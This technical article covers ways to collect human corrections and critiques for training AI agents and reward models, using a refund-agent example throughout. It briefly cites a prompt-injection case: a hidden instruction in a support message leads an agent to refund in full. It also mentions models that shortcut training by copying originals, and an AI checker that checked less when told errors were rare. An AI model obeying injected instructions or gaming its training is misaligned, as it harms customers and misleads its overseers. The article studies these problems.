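Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba have since used the critiques to train generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026). Developers usually reward such a model only for choosing correctly, but with two options it can often guess right. When the models chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with seven billion parameters.

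The Alibaba team therefore gives the model a reward of 1 for the right choice and a bonus if its main criticisms match those of a human critic. A wrong choice earns nothing, however good the critique sounds. Suppose the model prefers the message with the $31.50 refund because it is shorter. It gets the reward of 1 but misses the bonus, which it would have earned by pointing out that the policy doesn't cover the other item. Two models trained this way, with seven and eight billion parameters, chose more accurately on held-out data than models trained on choices alone.

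The human critiques were hard to replace with a model's judgment. In 49 hand-checked cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time alone and 92% of the time with a person's critique for comparison. Because human critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba also trained another model to predict the bonus on data that lacked them. The results were comparable to those from full human critiques.

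### Short reasons

Full critiques may be more than a reviewer needs to write. Even a single tick can tell the learner how much a choice matters. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, asked people to compare clips of a simulated car and tick any safety reasons for their choice. The reasons change the target for the reward model, whose loss on each pair is

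```
loss = −μ · log P − (1 − μ) · log(1 − P)
```

P is the probability the model assigns to the person's choice, and μ is its target. In one sensible setting, μ is 1 if the person chose a clip because the other was unsafe and 0.75 if they had an ordinary reason. With a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the chosen clip scores log 3, or about 1.10, higher than the other, while with a target of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A refund reviewer could use the same scheme to separate "pays money the policy doesn't allow" from "has a less friendly message".

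In tests with real users, the reasons improved the aspects of safety that users had named, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety. A reviewer who keeps ticking "overpayment" might likewise get an agent that is slow to pay valid refunds.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 choices between robot paths, with tags such as "smoothness" or "safe clearance". They trained a reward model to predict both the choices and the tags. A robot trained with it reached its goal in 77.5% of trials, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained only on a programmed reward. That baseline used no human feedback, so the ten-point difference can't be attributed to the tags.

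*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, in which each of 12 participants taught a robot both with and without explaining their choices. Explanations significantly increased the reward the robot achieved under the learned preferences. The participants also reported less physical effort than people in an earlier study who guided a robot by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire).

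Reasons also help predict individual reviewers' judgments. He et al. gave language models a few of an annotator's past judgments and asked them to predict new ones. The best setup was up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a model that knew nothing about the annotator. Spoken reasons brought the largest gains, while easily collected records of how the annotator had moved through the page often made predictions worse. A company that wants reasons therefore has to ask for them, since it can't reconstruct them from click logs.

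### Rewrites by people

Professional translators who edit machine drafts produce rewrites with no extra reviewing time. Companies usually publish the edited text and throw away the draft. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) kept both and used them as preference pairs in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*.

They preferred edits to choices because an earlier experiment had found people less consistent when choosing between two translations than when rating one on a five-point scale. One translation may be more fluent and the other more faithful, so a person asked to choose has to weigh fluency against faithfulness. An editor avoids this problem because they wrote the second text to improve on the first.

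The experiment used 7,000 edited translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian. The scores below come from XCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality; higher scores are better.

| Source of the translation | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Human edits of those drafts | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Model after SFT on the edits | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Model after preference training only | 95.9 | 89.7 |
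| Model after SFT, then the best preference training | 95.9 | 95.9 |

Preference training alone did badly in Russian because the starting model often translated its instructions instead of the text, and widening the gap between a draft and its edit did not teach it the task. SFT did teach it, but also made the faulty German drafts more probable, since they shared most of their words with the edits. Combining SFT with preference training avoided both problems.

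The final models scored slightly but significantly higher than the human edits, though no people judged the translations. Berger and colleagues also did not test ordinary choices on the same texts. Their results therefore support keeping the draft next to the edit, but do not show that edits work better than verdicts.

### Judging without being able to write

The main objection to corrections is that people can often judge what they could not write, which is also why comparisons became standard in RLHF. Pairwise choices can improve a system that writes better than its reviewers, but a reviewer's rewrite may be worse than what the system would have written.

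Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this problem at Amazon's translation service in *StalePO*. They had thousands of human edits of translations from older systems, but their current model already translated better than most of the edited texts. They measured the share of English-to-Hindi translations that passed all seven of their quality checks. SFT on the edits raised this share by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO made no measurable difference.

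The old edits were still better than the new model in a few ways, mainly in following the company's style. To make the model learn from these strengths without imitating the rest of the edits, Dhaipule and colleagues designed a loss that tends to lower the probability of both the draft and its edit, but lowers the draft's more, while keeping the model close to its own earlier translations. The share of translations that passed every check then rose by 14.9 points, or by 13.8 when professional translators did the checking, though accuracy got slightly worse. For Turkish, the gain was 4.6 points, but there the researchers used all edits, not just those about style and punctuation.

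These editors may have been skilled, but they started from weak drafts and kept much of the wording, as editors are supposed to. The same lesson applies to reviewers who write less well than the system. Imitating their text makes little sense, but the direction of their changes may still be informative. The results from Berger and colleagues fit this account, since SFT brought their model up to the editors' level and preference training took it slightly further.

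Old corrections may also still be useful for training newer models. Xu and colleagues collected corrections to the replies of chatbots with about three billion parameters, then used them in training BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion. BlenderBot 3 gave good replies 64.8% of the time, against 43.0% for a model of the same size that had seen only a few examples. It was also trained on other data, so the improvement can't all be credited to the corrections, but they seem to have remained useful to a much larger model that had not yet learned the task.

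Judging can also be harder than the objection implies. NVIDIA required specialist qualifications both from the people who chose between answers about science or code and from those who wrote critiques. A reviewer who doesn't know the refund policy can't reliably approve, reject or correct the $84.00 refund. The difference in difficulty between judging and writing is largest for long work whose quality is apparent on reading, and it almost disappears when the reviewer has to work out the answer to check it.

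### Letting a model draft the correction

One reply to the objection is that the reviewer doesn't have to write anything. The reviewer points out the fault, a model drafts the fix, and the reviewer approves it. CH-Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for the first two steps. They found that a small model's rewrites, based on people's marks, produced better training data than people's choices did. The rewrites were also probably closer to what the model could learn to write than an expert's prose would have been, because the model being trained had written them itself.

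The third step is less certain. That study reports only the automatic check on the rewrites, so it does not show what human approval would add. Approving a draft is also a verdict and has the same weaknesses as any other. If the model misreads the policy and drafts a refund of $52.50, the reviewer must notice the error and have a way to enter the correct amount, $31.50.

People who work from a draft can miss errors that read smoothly. In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, the translation system changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the human editors left the error in while they worked on more obvious faults. A reviewer who only approves drafts has even less reason to check each name and number.

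Models don't always follow the reviewer's notes. The first editing model that Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critique named clear faults. The human editors had kept most of each original, so the model could easily get a low training loss by copying it. Further training with a reward model for edits, trained to prefer good edits to bad or missing ones, stopped this. A general model not trained for editing also did worse than the specialized one on difficult requests (85.4 against 87.0 on Arena Hard), and sometimes added remarks such as "Here's the edited response:".

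Model-drafted fixes help reviewers who lack writing skill, but not those who lack knowledge of the subject. For example, a reviewer who can recognize a good explanation of a tax rule can use a model to write one. But if the reviewer doesn't know the rule, they can't tell whether the draft is right, and a second model-written version may repeat the same mistake more fluently.

### Choosing by task and reviewer

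The recommendations below assume that reviewers can at least judge the work. If they can't, the case should go to someone who can, whatever kind of feedback the review screen collects. No experiment has compared all these options on one task, so several recommendations are extrapolations from the studies above.

| Task | Reviewer can judge but not write | Reviewer can also write |
|---|---|---|
| One value or tool call, such as a refund amount | Mark the wrong value and pass the case to someone who can supply the right one | Enter the right value |
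| Long answer with a few local faults | Mark passages and tick reasons; a model rewrites them and the reviewer checks the result | The same, with hand edits where the model's fix fails |
| Translation or other text that people edit anyway | Mark wrong words, with a separate option for missing ones | Edit the text and keep the draft |
| Difficult technical work, such as code | Choose between two versions and give a short reason | Write a critique; a specialist or a trained model makes the edit |
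| Matters of taste, such as tone | Choose between two versions on a few named criteria | The same, plus a rewrite of any passage the reviewer feels strongly about |
| Work the system already does better than the reviewer could | Choose between two versions | Correct specific faults only, and don't train the system to imitate the whole edited text |
| Feedback from ordinary users | Thumbs up or down, with an optional comment | The same, with an optional edit box |

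## Building the editing screen and checking what reviewers write

A reviewer who knows that the refund should be $31.50 needs somewhere to enter it. The simplest screen would let them type over the agent's output, but that would erase the $84.00. An editing screen should therefore show the output twice, as a locked original and as a copy that the reviewer can change. After the review, the screen for the refund case might look like this:

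| Part of the screen | Refund call | Message to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Original (locked) | amount: 84.00 | We have refunded your order. |
| Verdict | wrong | wrong |
| Corrected copy | amount: 31.50 | We have refunded $31.50 for the damaged item. |
| Difference | − 84.00, + 31.50 | − your order, + $31.50 for the damaged item |
| Format check | passed | none |
| Reason (optional) | The policy covers only the damaged item | Has to match the refund call |

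### The parts of the screen

*Trajectory Correction → SFT/DPO Training Data*, the manual for a correction screen in the open-source annotation tool Potato, describes a card for each step of an agent's run, with a locked original and an editable copy. The locked original preserves the rejected half of a preference pair. By default, reviewers can change only the action in each step, such as a tool call. The project's owner can also let them edit the agent's reasoning and final answer, so that the corrections can teach a model about those too.

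Labelbox's *Teaching agents to use tools with human supervision* (2025) describes an editor in which reviewers can change the tool the agent called and the arguments it passed. That would help if the agent had issued store credit to a customer who was due a refund. Editing a call doesn't update what the tool returned, though, so the later steps may no longer fit. An earlier Labelbox post (2025) shows reviewers editing an agent's reasoning and final report too. Reviewers can only correct steps they can follow. In *Agent Trajectory Explorer*, Desmond, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that the raw record of an agent's run is a poor format for people, and they built a visual display for it at IBM.

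Filling the editable copy with the original text saves the reviewer from retyping what is already right. It also keeps those parts identical, so any differences are more likely to be deliberate. Potato's editor does this, and so does the editor in LangWatch, a platform for monitoring language-model applications. LangWatch's "Suggest correction" button copies the agent's reply into a field called "Expected output".

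A live display of the differences helps the reviewer notice accidental changes, such as a deleted order number. In January 2026, Langfuse, another monitoring platform, added a field for corrected outputs with a view of this kind, described in *Corrected Outputs for Traces and Observations* (Mayerhofer, 2026). Potato marks inserted words in green and deleted words in red. It compares whole words, so a call without spaces, such as `refund(amount=84.00)`, may appear entirely changed when the reviewer has altered only the number. Potato also counts the changed characters, which is more informative in such cases.

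A reset button restores the original if the reviewer changes their mind. Without one, a half-undone edit can end up in the data as a correction. The editing tool in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) had an undo function and logged every edit in order. For a refund, such a log would show that the reviewer first typed $52.50 and then changed it.

Format validation applies mainly to tool calls. In Langfuse, reviewers can switch between plain text and a mode that checks whether the correction is valid JSON, a common format for structured data. The check catches a missing quotation mark that would make the call unusable, but not a wrong amount, because 52.50 and 31.50 are both valid numbers.

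A field where reviewers give the reason for each correction lets engineers sort the corrections later. Potato can require a reason for each edited field, but doesn't by default. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had every editor summarize their changes, then used a language model to compare the summary with the critiques the editor had received. They left any critique that the summary didn't address out of the training data, so that their editing model wouldn't learn to ignore critiques.

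The screen also needs a verdict that is separate from the edit. Otherwise, an unchanged copy could mean that the reviewer approved the output or never read it. Potato makes no training pair from an unedited run, but a project can add a separate form for scoring each step. LangWatch keeps scores apart from suggested corrections, and Labelbox offers ratings for whole runs and for single messages. The editors in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* scored both the original and their edit from 1 to 10. Two scores can show that a correction improved an output without making it good. For instance, cutting the refund from $84.00 to $52.50 might raise the score only from 2 to 3.

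Reviewers should also be able to skip a case. The editors who worked on *Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine-written texts with expert edits, could skip a text if it needed no changes or too many, and the researchers discarded both groups. A review team should provide a separate button for each reason, because the first is an approval and the second indicates a serious failure.

### When a rejection means extra work

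If reviewers must write a correction every time they reject an output, approving it is easier than rejecting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this requirement in a randomized experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, and the researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.

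Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer figures overall. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy did not suffer. It was 68%, against 66% for the other participants, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. That change is still bad for a refund agent, because a needless rejection leads to a second look, whereas a wrong approval lets the overpayment stand and enters the data as a good example.

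Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people should judge the outputs and another should correct the ones that fail. Asking the same reviewer for a verdict before opening the correction field probably isn't enough, because reviewers soon learn that "wrong" leads to more work. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used separate groups but saw a similar incentive among their editors. In the cases they examined where an editor had disagreed with a critique, the critic was right much more often. They attribute this to editors saving effort by overlooking faults that need major changes, which critics have no such reason to ignore.

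In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which figures counted, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. The $84.00 refund resembles the last two kinds, because it is a real figure from the order and only the refund policy shows that it's the wrong one. Displaying the policy next to the refund call is sensible, but these results suggest that many reviewers would still miss the error.

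Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect on accuracy, though the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. People who were more skeptical of AI did better than enthusiasts because they accepted fewer wrong figures. This could be a problem for a company that recruits its reviewers from the team that built the agent, since that team may be enthusiastic about AI.

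### Prefilled drafts and missed errors

A prefilled copy also suggests an answer. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or wording on later judgments, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how people write when an AI's suggestions appear automatically in their text. One participant described the suggestions as "more like a default", and some participants didn't feel they had chosen to include them.

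Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm of wrong suggestions compared with showing none, because they also include the help that correct suggestions gave. Even so, a reviewer who has just approved ten correct refunds is in a similar position when the $84.00 refund appears.

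People who edit text also miss a lot. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied machine translations into French of research abstracts about language technology. Sixteen researchers from that field and four translators or linguists edited the drafts. Minder and colleagues then annotated 24 abstracts that both groups had edited, and their counts give the following rates:

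| | Researchers in the field | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed, but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Correct passages that editors changed | 132 | 75 |
| Made worse by the change | 33 (25%) | 26 (35%) |

Knowledge of the subject evidently helped, although many of the researchers had the unusual advantage of editing their own abstracts. The last two rows show that between a quarter and a third of the changes to correct text introduced an error, which is a reason to discourage unnecessary edits. Nobody translated the abstracts from scratch, so the figures don't show how many errors were missed because of anchoring and how many because they were hard to see.

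*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 novices who wrote audio descriptions of videos for blind and low-vision audiences, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from an AI draft. Good drafts saved time and effort, while poor ones led to more deletion and major rewriting. The draft's wording could influence later edits, and some subtle inaccuracies remained.

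Drafts don't always save time, either. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would writing their own. But careful editing can remove most serious errors. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

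A blank box avoids the anchor, but the reviewer then has to write everything in their own style, including the parts the agent got right. The two versions in the preference pair then differ in greeting, length and sentence structure as well as in the refund. Edited drafts stay much closer to the original. In the study by Minder and colleagues, editors made roughly 7 to 24 word changes per hundred words, depending on the group and the translation system. A training method can more easily connect a preference with the refund amount when little else has changed.

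The choice can differ by field. The screen could prefill the message but, for large refunds, leave the amount blank and hide the agent's figure until the reviewer has worked out their own from the order and the policy. This follows from the evidence on anchoring, but the studies above did not test it.

Another possible remedy is to highlight suspicious passages. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with professional translators in *QE4PE*, planting 13 critical errors in the drafts. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors than those who did not. But with highlights, translators into Italian also edited more than twice as much text, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. Most participants said the highlights had not influenced them. A company that adds highlights to its screen should therefore measure their effect rather than rely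 on reviewers' opinions of them.

### Checking corrections blind

Since reviewers miss errors and sometimes add new ones, a second person should check a random sample of corrections, along with any that involve large sums. The checker sees the customer's request, the order, the policy and both versions of the agent's work. The two versions appear in random order, without names, reasons or colors marking the changes. The checker picks the better version or declares a tie, then records whether each is acceptable to send.

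Hiding the source matters because people judge texts partly by who they think wrote them. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators favored academic texts labeled "human-written" over identical texts labeled "AI-generated", even when the label was false. A checker who knows which version is a colleague's correction may favor it for the same reason. Blinding won't be perfect, since a typing error or a colleague's favorite phrase can reveal which version is the correction.

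A comparison reveals only differences between the two versions. If the agent addressed the customer by the wrong name and the reviewer missed it, both versions contain the error and the correction can still win. Errors of this kind are common in some settings. In a newsroom study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), an editor traced 11 of the 15 major errors in finished news videos to an AI tool. The journalists had filmed the videos with those errors still in the text. (The count leaves out any errors that they caught, so it doesn't show how careful they were.)

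### Planting errors

To estimate how many faults reviewers miss, the team can insert known errors into the agent's output from closed cases and mix these cases into the normal queue. Sarti and colleagues created such errors by negating statements, changing numbers, reversing the meaning of adjectives and corrupting acronyms. A refund team might swap two prices, name the wrong item or delete the sentence that tells the customer when the money will arrive.

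The deletions are important because AI checkers can miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI checkers on them. Together, the checkers found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, and correct 120 real ones over the same period. If planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, there were about 120 / 0.8 = 150 real errors, and reviewers missed about 30 of them. But with only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 67% to 89%, so reviewers may have missed anywhere from about 15 to 59 real errors. The team should also report the catch rate for each kind of error, because an average can conceal a low rate for one kind, such as the 31% for rule-based errors in the emissions experiment.

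Planted cases must never reach a customer or the training data. The queue should also include outputs known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

### Testing facts and tool arguments by machine

Software can check many corrections more reliably than a second person. For the refund agent, it could test whether:

- the amount equals the total price of the items reported as damaged
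- the amount in the message matches the amount in the refund call
- the order number and item names exist in the order database

The second test catches corrections that fix the call but leave a message promising the full $84.00. These tests should run when the reviewer saves the correction, while they still remember the case well. A failed test should prompt the reviewer to look again but not block the correction, because the policy may allow exceptions that the software doesn't cover.

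A language model can look for problems that are hard to express as rules, but results vary widely between models. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, so using several different checkers may catch more errors than using one. It would also produce more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

What the checking model is told about a draft can also affect how much it checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer could look up figures to verify another model's drafts. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true rate was 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. It could recognize errors, since it fixed the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the mistake. The experiment doesn't show how people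 would behave, but it is a good reason not to tell a checking model that an experienced reviewer has already approved the text.

### An audit of 200 corrections

Suppose the company has collected 5,000 corrections and draws 200 at random for a blind check. The checkers prefer the correction in 150 cases (75%), declare a tie in 30 (15%) and prefer the agent's original in 20 (10%). The 95% interval for the last figure runs from about 7% to 15%, so probably between 330 and 750 of the 5,000 corrections are worse than the outputs they were meant to improve.

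The company can use the 150 preferred corrections as the chosen outputs in preference pairs. Before also training the agent to imitate them, it should confirm that the checkers found them acceptable, since a correction to $52.50 would be preferred and still be wrong. If 12 of the 150 are wrong, the company should send them back to a reviewer who can supply the right answer, leaving 138 for the agent to imitate.

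The 30 ties should not become preference pairs, because neither version is clearly better. Suppose both versions are acceptable in 22 of them. In those, the reviewer probably made an unnecessary edit, and the original can count as approved. People often disagree about whether a text needs editing. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of language tests in Slovak, annotators rechecked 30 machine translations that a native speaker had selected as needing edits, and judged 16 of them already good enough. In the other eight ties, both versions are wrong, so they need someone who knows the policy better.

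The 20 cases in which the original won should go to a third person, since the checker may have made the mistake. If checkers pick the wrong version in 5% of the cases in which the correction is better, about eight of these 20 will be false alarms. If the third person confirms the other 12, the company should remove those corrections from the training data. It could reverse the pairs, marking the agent's output as chosen and the reviewer's as rejected, but the agent would learn to avoid a reviewer's mistake that it might never have made itself.

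The company should also find out who made the 12 mistakes. If nine of them come from one reviewer who misread the refund policy, it should recheck all of that reviewer's refund corrections among the 5,000. If the mistakes come from many reviewers, the more likely cause is the wording of the policy or the design of the screen.

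## Correcting a run of many steps

When a reviewer corrects a number in a message, the rest of the message can usually stay as it is. A tool call is harder to correct afterward, because everything the agent did next depended on what the tool returned. Suppose a reviewer opens the saved log of the refund case, changes the amount in the refund call and rewrites the message to match:

| Step | Original log | Edited log |
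|---|---|---|
| Refund call | amount: 84.00 | amount: 31.50 |
| Observation | refunded: 84.00 | refunded: 84.00 |
| Message | We have refunded your order. | We have refunded $31.50 for the damaged item. |

The refund tool paid out $84.00 and never received a request for $31.50, so the edited log describes events that never happened. Developers usually train an agent only on its own steps, so it wouldn't learn to produce the tool's output. But it would still read that output before writing the message, and training would make it more likely to tell a customer "$31.50" just after the tool had returned "84.00". With enough examples like this, the agent could learn to ignore what its tools return.

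The reviewer could type in a new observation, "refunded: 31.50", which is a reasonable guess here. Guessing wouldn't work for a corrected search query, because the reviewer doesn't know what the new query would have returned.

### What to do with the rest of the run

The simplest remedy is to delete everything after the corrected call. This leaves the true history up to that point and the call the agent should have made. Together with the original call, that is enough for a preference pair. But the agent gets no example of the right confirmation message, and nobody has checked that the corrected call would have worked.

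Another remedy is to return to a saved state and let the agent continue from there. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, calls this "time travel". The software saves checkpoints during a run, and a developer can change the state at one of them and resume. Steps before the checkpoint don't run again, but later steps do, including requests to outside services, which may return different results. LangChain explains that the new run becomes a separate branch of the history, so the original remains available for comparison.

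A checkpoint restores the agent's state but not the customer's bank balance. If the team resumes the refund case with the real refund tool, the customer gets $31.50 on top of the $84.00.

Rerunning the tools in a test environment avoids this. The team needs a copy of the refund tool that moves no money, and the order and policy as they were at the time. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a system that reruns agents this way with only simulated tools. The paper does not cover real side effects. The agent may also behave differently the second time, because hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at their least random setting.

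If nobody can rerun the tools, a person or a model can write what would probably have happened and mark it as hypothetical. In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed three small corrections for each step of a failed run, and the system checked whether any of them would turn the failure into a success. The system ran the corrected code for programming tasks, but a model predicted the outcome for arithmetic, web search and medical browsing. The system repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%), but 354 of those repairs were on tasks with predicted outcomes, so nearly two thirds of the "validated" corrections depend on a model's prediction.

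| Remedy | What it yields | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the run at the edit | One corrected step with its true history | Only the log | No evidence that the correction works |
| Resume with the real tools | A complete, real continuation | A checkpoint from before the error | Can repeat payments and other real actions |
| Rerun in a test environment | A complete continuation without real effects | Copies of the tools and their data | The copies may differ from the real system |
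| Mark the rest as hypothetical | A plausible continuation | Someone, or a model, to write it | The prediction may be wrong |

Cutting is a sensible default for the refund team. A test environment is worth building if the team also wants complete runs for the agent to imitate. Hypothetical continuations can help a reviewer think through a case, but the agent shouldn't learn to imitate observations that a model made up.

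### Finding the step where the error began

All these remedies depend on the reviewer correcting the right step. The $84.00 appears in the refund call, but the error may have begun earlier. Suppose the agent had retrieved an old version of the policy, which allowed refunds for whole orders. Under that version, $84.00 was the right amount. Changing the call to $31.50 would then teach the agent to disregard the policy it retrieved, when it should learn to retrieve the current one.

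Shah gives a similar example, in which a message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey in one step and calls the refund tool in the next, so blaming the call would miss the decision that led to it.

Researchers try to find a failed run's decisive error, which *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as the earliest step where replacing the agent's wrong action with a right one would have made the run succeed. People who have only the log must often guess which step that is, because they can't see what would have happened after the replacement. Annotators for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced a set of failed runs called Who&When, were told to choose a single step and to mark uncertain cases for discussion and a vote. Ma and colleagues report that the annotators were uncertain about 15–30%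 of their labels and initially disagreed on about 20%.

When Ma and colleagues rechecked 29 of the cases, they found 14 uncertain. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In seven, they saw no clear error at the step the annotators had chosen. GPT-5 found the labeled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some apparent failures of automatic methods may be due to problems with the labels.

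Automatic methods also tend to pick steps that come too late. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call the cause "downstream contamination". In one of their examples, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts look worse than the original click. Their method scores each step separately, then raises the scores of earlier steps that suspicious later steps depend on. It estimates this dependence from a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of a text. With a nine-billion-parameter model, the method found the decisive step in 23% to 62% of runs, depending on the dataset. That is accurate enough to suggest where a reviewer should look first, but not to choose the step for them.

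A team with a test environment can also look for the step by experiment. Shah's system goes back to a step, lets the same agent choose again from there, and repeats this many times to see how often the outcome changes. Suppose the refund team does this 20 times for each step (the numbers are invented):

| Rerun from | Runs that still refund $84.00 |
|---|---|
| Order lookup | 10 of 20 |
| Reasoning about the policy | 11 of 20 |
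| Refund call | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation message | 20 of 20 |

The order lookup appears to matter only because rerunning it also gives the agent a new chance to reason about the policy. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. In this run, that step is the reasoning, because the agent has already settled on the amount by the time it makes the call.

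This rule can't divide the blame when a failure needs two errors together. Shah handles these cases with Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over different combinations of fixed and rerun steps. In a simulated failure that needed two errors, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant step almost nothing. Shah checked both methods only on small simulated systems with known causes, and both require many runs. Even the simple table above takes 80 runs for one refund.

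Ma and colleagues test a suspected error by editing the agent's instructions or plan at that point and rerunning the rest. This turned 18% and 28% of failures into successes on two sets of general assistant tasks, and 49% on a set of math problems. A successful rerun shows that the edit was enough to fix the run, but they found that several different changes could often repair the same run.

It's therefore more practical for a reviewer to look for the first step that a careful support worker, seeing only what the agent had seen so far, would have done differently. If the agent had retrieved the current policy, that step is probably its reasoning about the refund. The reviewer doesn't need to find the only possible cause. Numbering the steps on the screen may also help. When Ma and colleagues added step numbers and a short reminder of the annotators' instructions to the log, GPT-4o's accuracy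 on one part of Who&When rose from 6% to 24%, though they didn't test this on people. If a model suggests the step, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model's suggestion separate from the person's decision and allowing "unresolved" as an answer.

### Stopping the agent before the call

Correcting the refund before it goes out avoids the outdated observation altogether. The tool runs with the right amount, and the agent reads a true result. LangChain offers middleware for this, which is software that sits between the agent's model and its tools. It pauses the agent when the model proposes a tool call that needs review, and a person then makes one of four decisions:

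| Decision | What happens | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The tool runs as proposed | The customer gets $84.00 |
| Edit | The tool runs with the reviewer's changes | The customer gets $31.50 |
| Reject | The tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reviewer's feedback | The agent reads "refund only the damaged item" and can try again |
| Respond | The model receives the reviewer's text as the tool's result | The reviewer answers a question from the agent, such as whether a photo is needed |

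LangChain warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the model treats the text as a successful result. If a reviewer refused a refund by responding "no, too much", the agent might tell the customer that the refund had gone through.

Edits and rejections also produce different training data. An edit supplies the right call for the exact state in which the agent proposed the wrong one. After a rejection, the agent itself produces the corrected call, and the reviewer has to check that call too. The timing of the operator's intervention can also be informative, as the discussion of preference pairs explains.

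A reviewer may take hours to answer, so the software has to save the paused agent's state, including the conversation so far, under an identifier called a thread ID. Resuming the run requires the same ID. In production, the state should be saved in a database, because state kept only in memory is lost when the program restarts.

Several details matter when the tool moves money:

- A team can choose to pause only some calls, such as refunds above $50. The software checks this condition again when the agent resumes, and if it no longer holds, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. Suppose the condition is that the day's refunds have passed $1,000. A reviewer who rejects a refund the next morning, when the total is back to zero, would not stop it.
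- Resuming restarts the interrupted part of the program from its beginning, as LangChain notes, so any code before the pause runs twice. If that code emails the customer that the refund is under review, the customer gets two emails.
- In one mode, a reviewer can answer several pending calls at once. If one answer is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their calls still appear as pending, and answering them again runs the tools a second time. A refund tool that refuses a repeated case number would prevent a double payment.

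LangChain's documentation advises reviewers to edit a call conservatively, since a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected. In the refund case, the agent has already reasoned that the customer is owed $84.00, so if it reads that the tool refunded $31.50, it may conclude that $52.50 is still due and issue a second refund. By default, the middleware adds a note to the result saying that a reviewer replaced the call, which should make a second refund less likely. When the agent's whole plan is wrong, rejecting the call and explaining why is probably safer than editing it.

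### Starting from the agent's own mistakes

A company could avoid all this work by training the agent to imitate skilled support workers handling cases from start to finish, but the agent would still make mistakes and then face situations it has never seen. Skilled workers rarely refund too much, for example, so their records seldom show what to do after an excessive refund.

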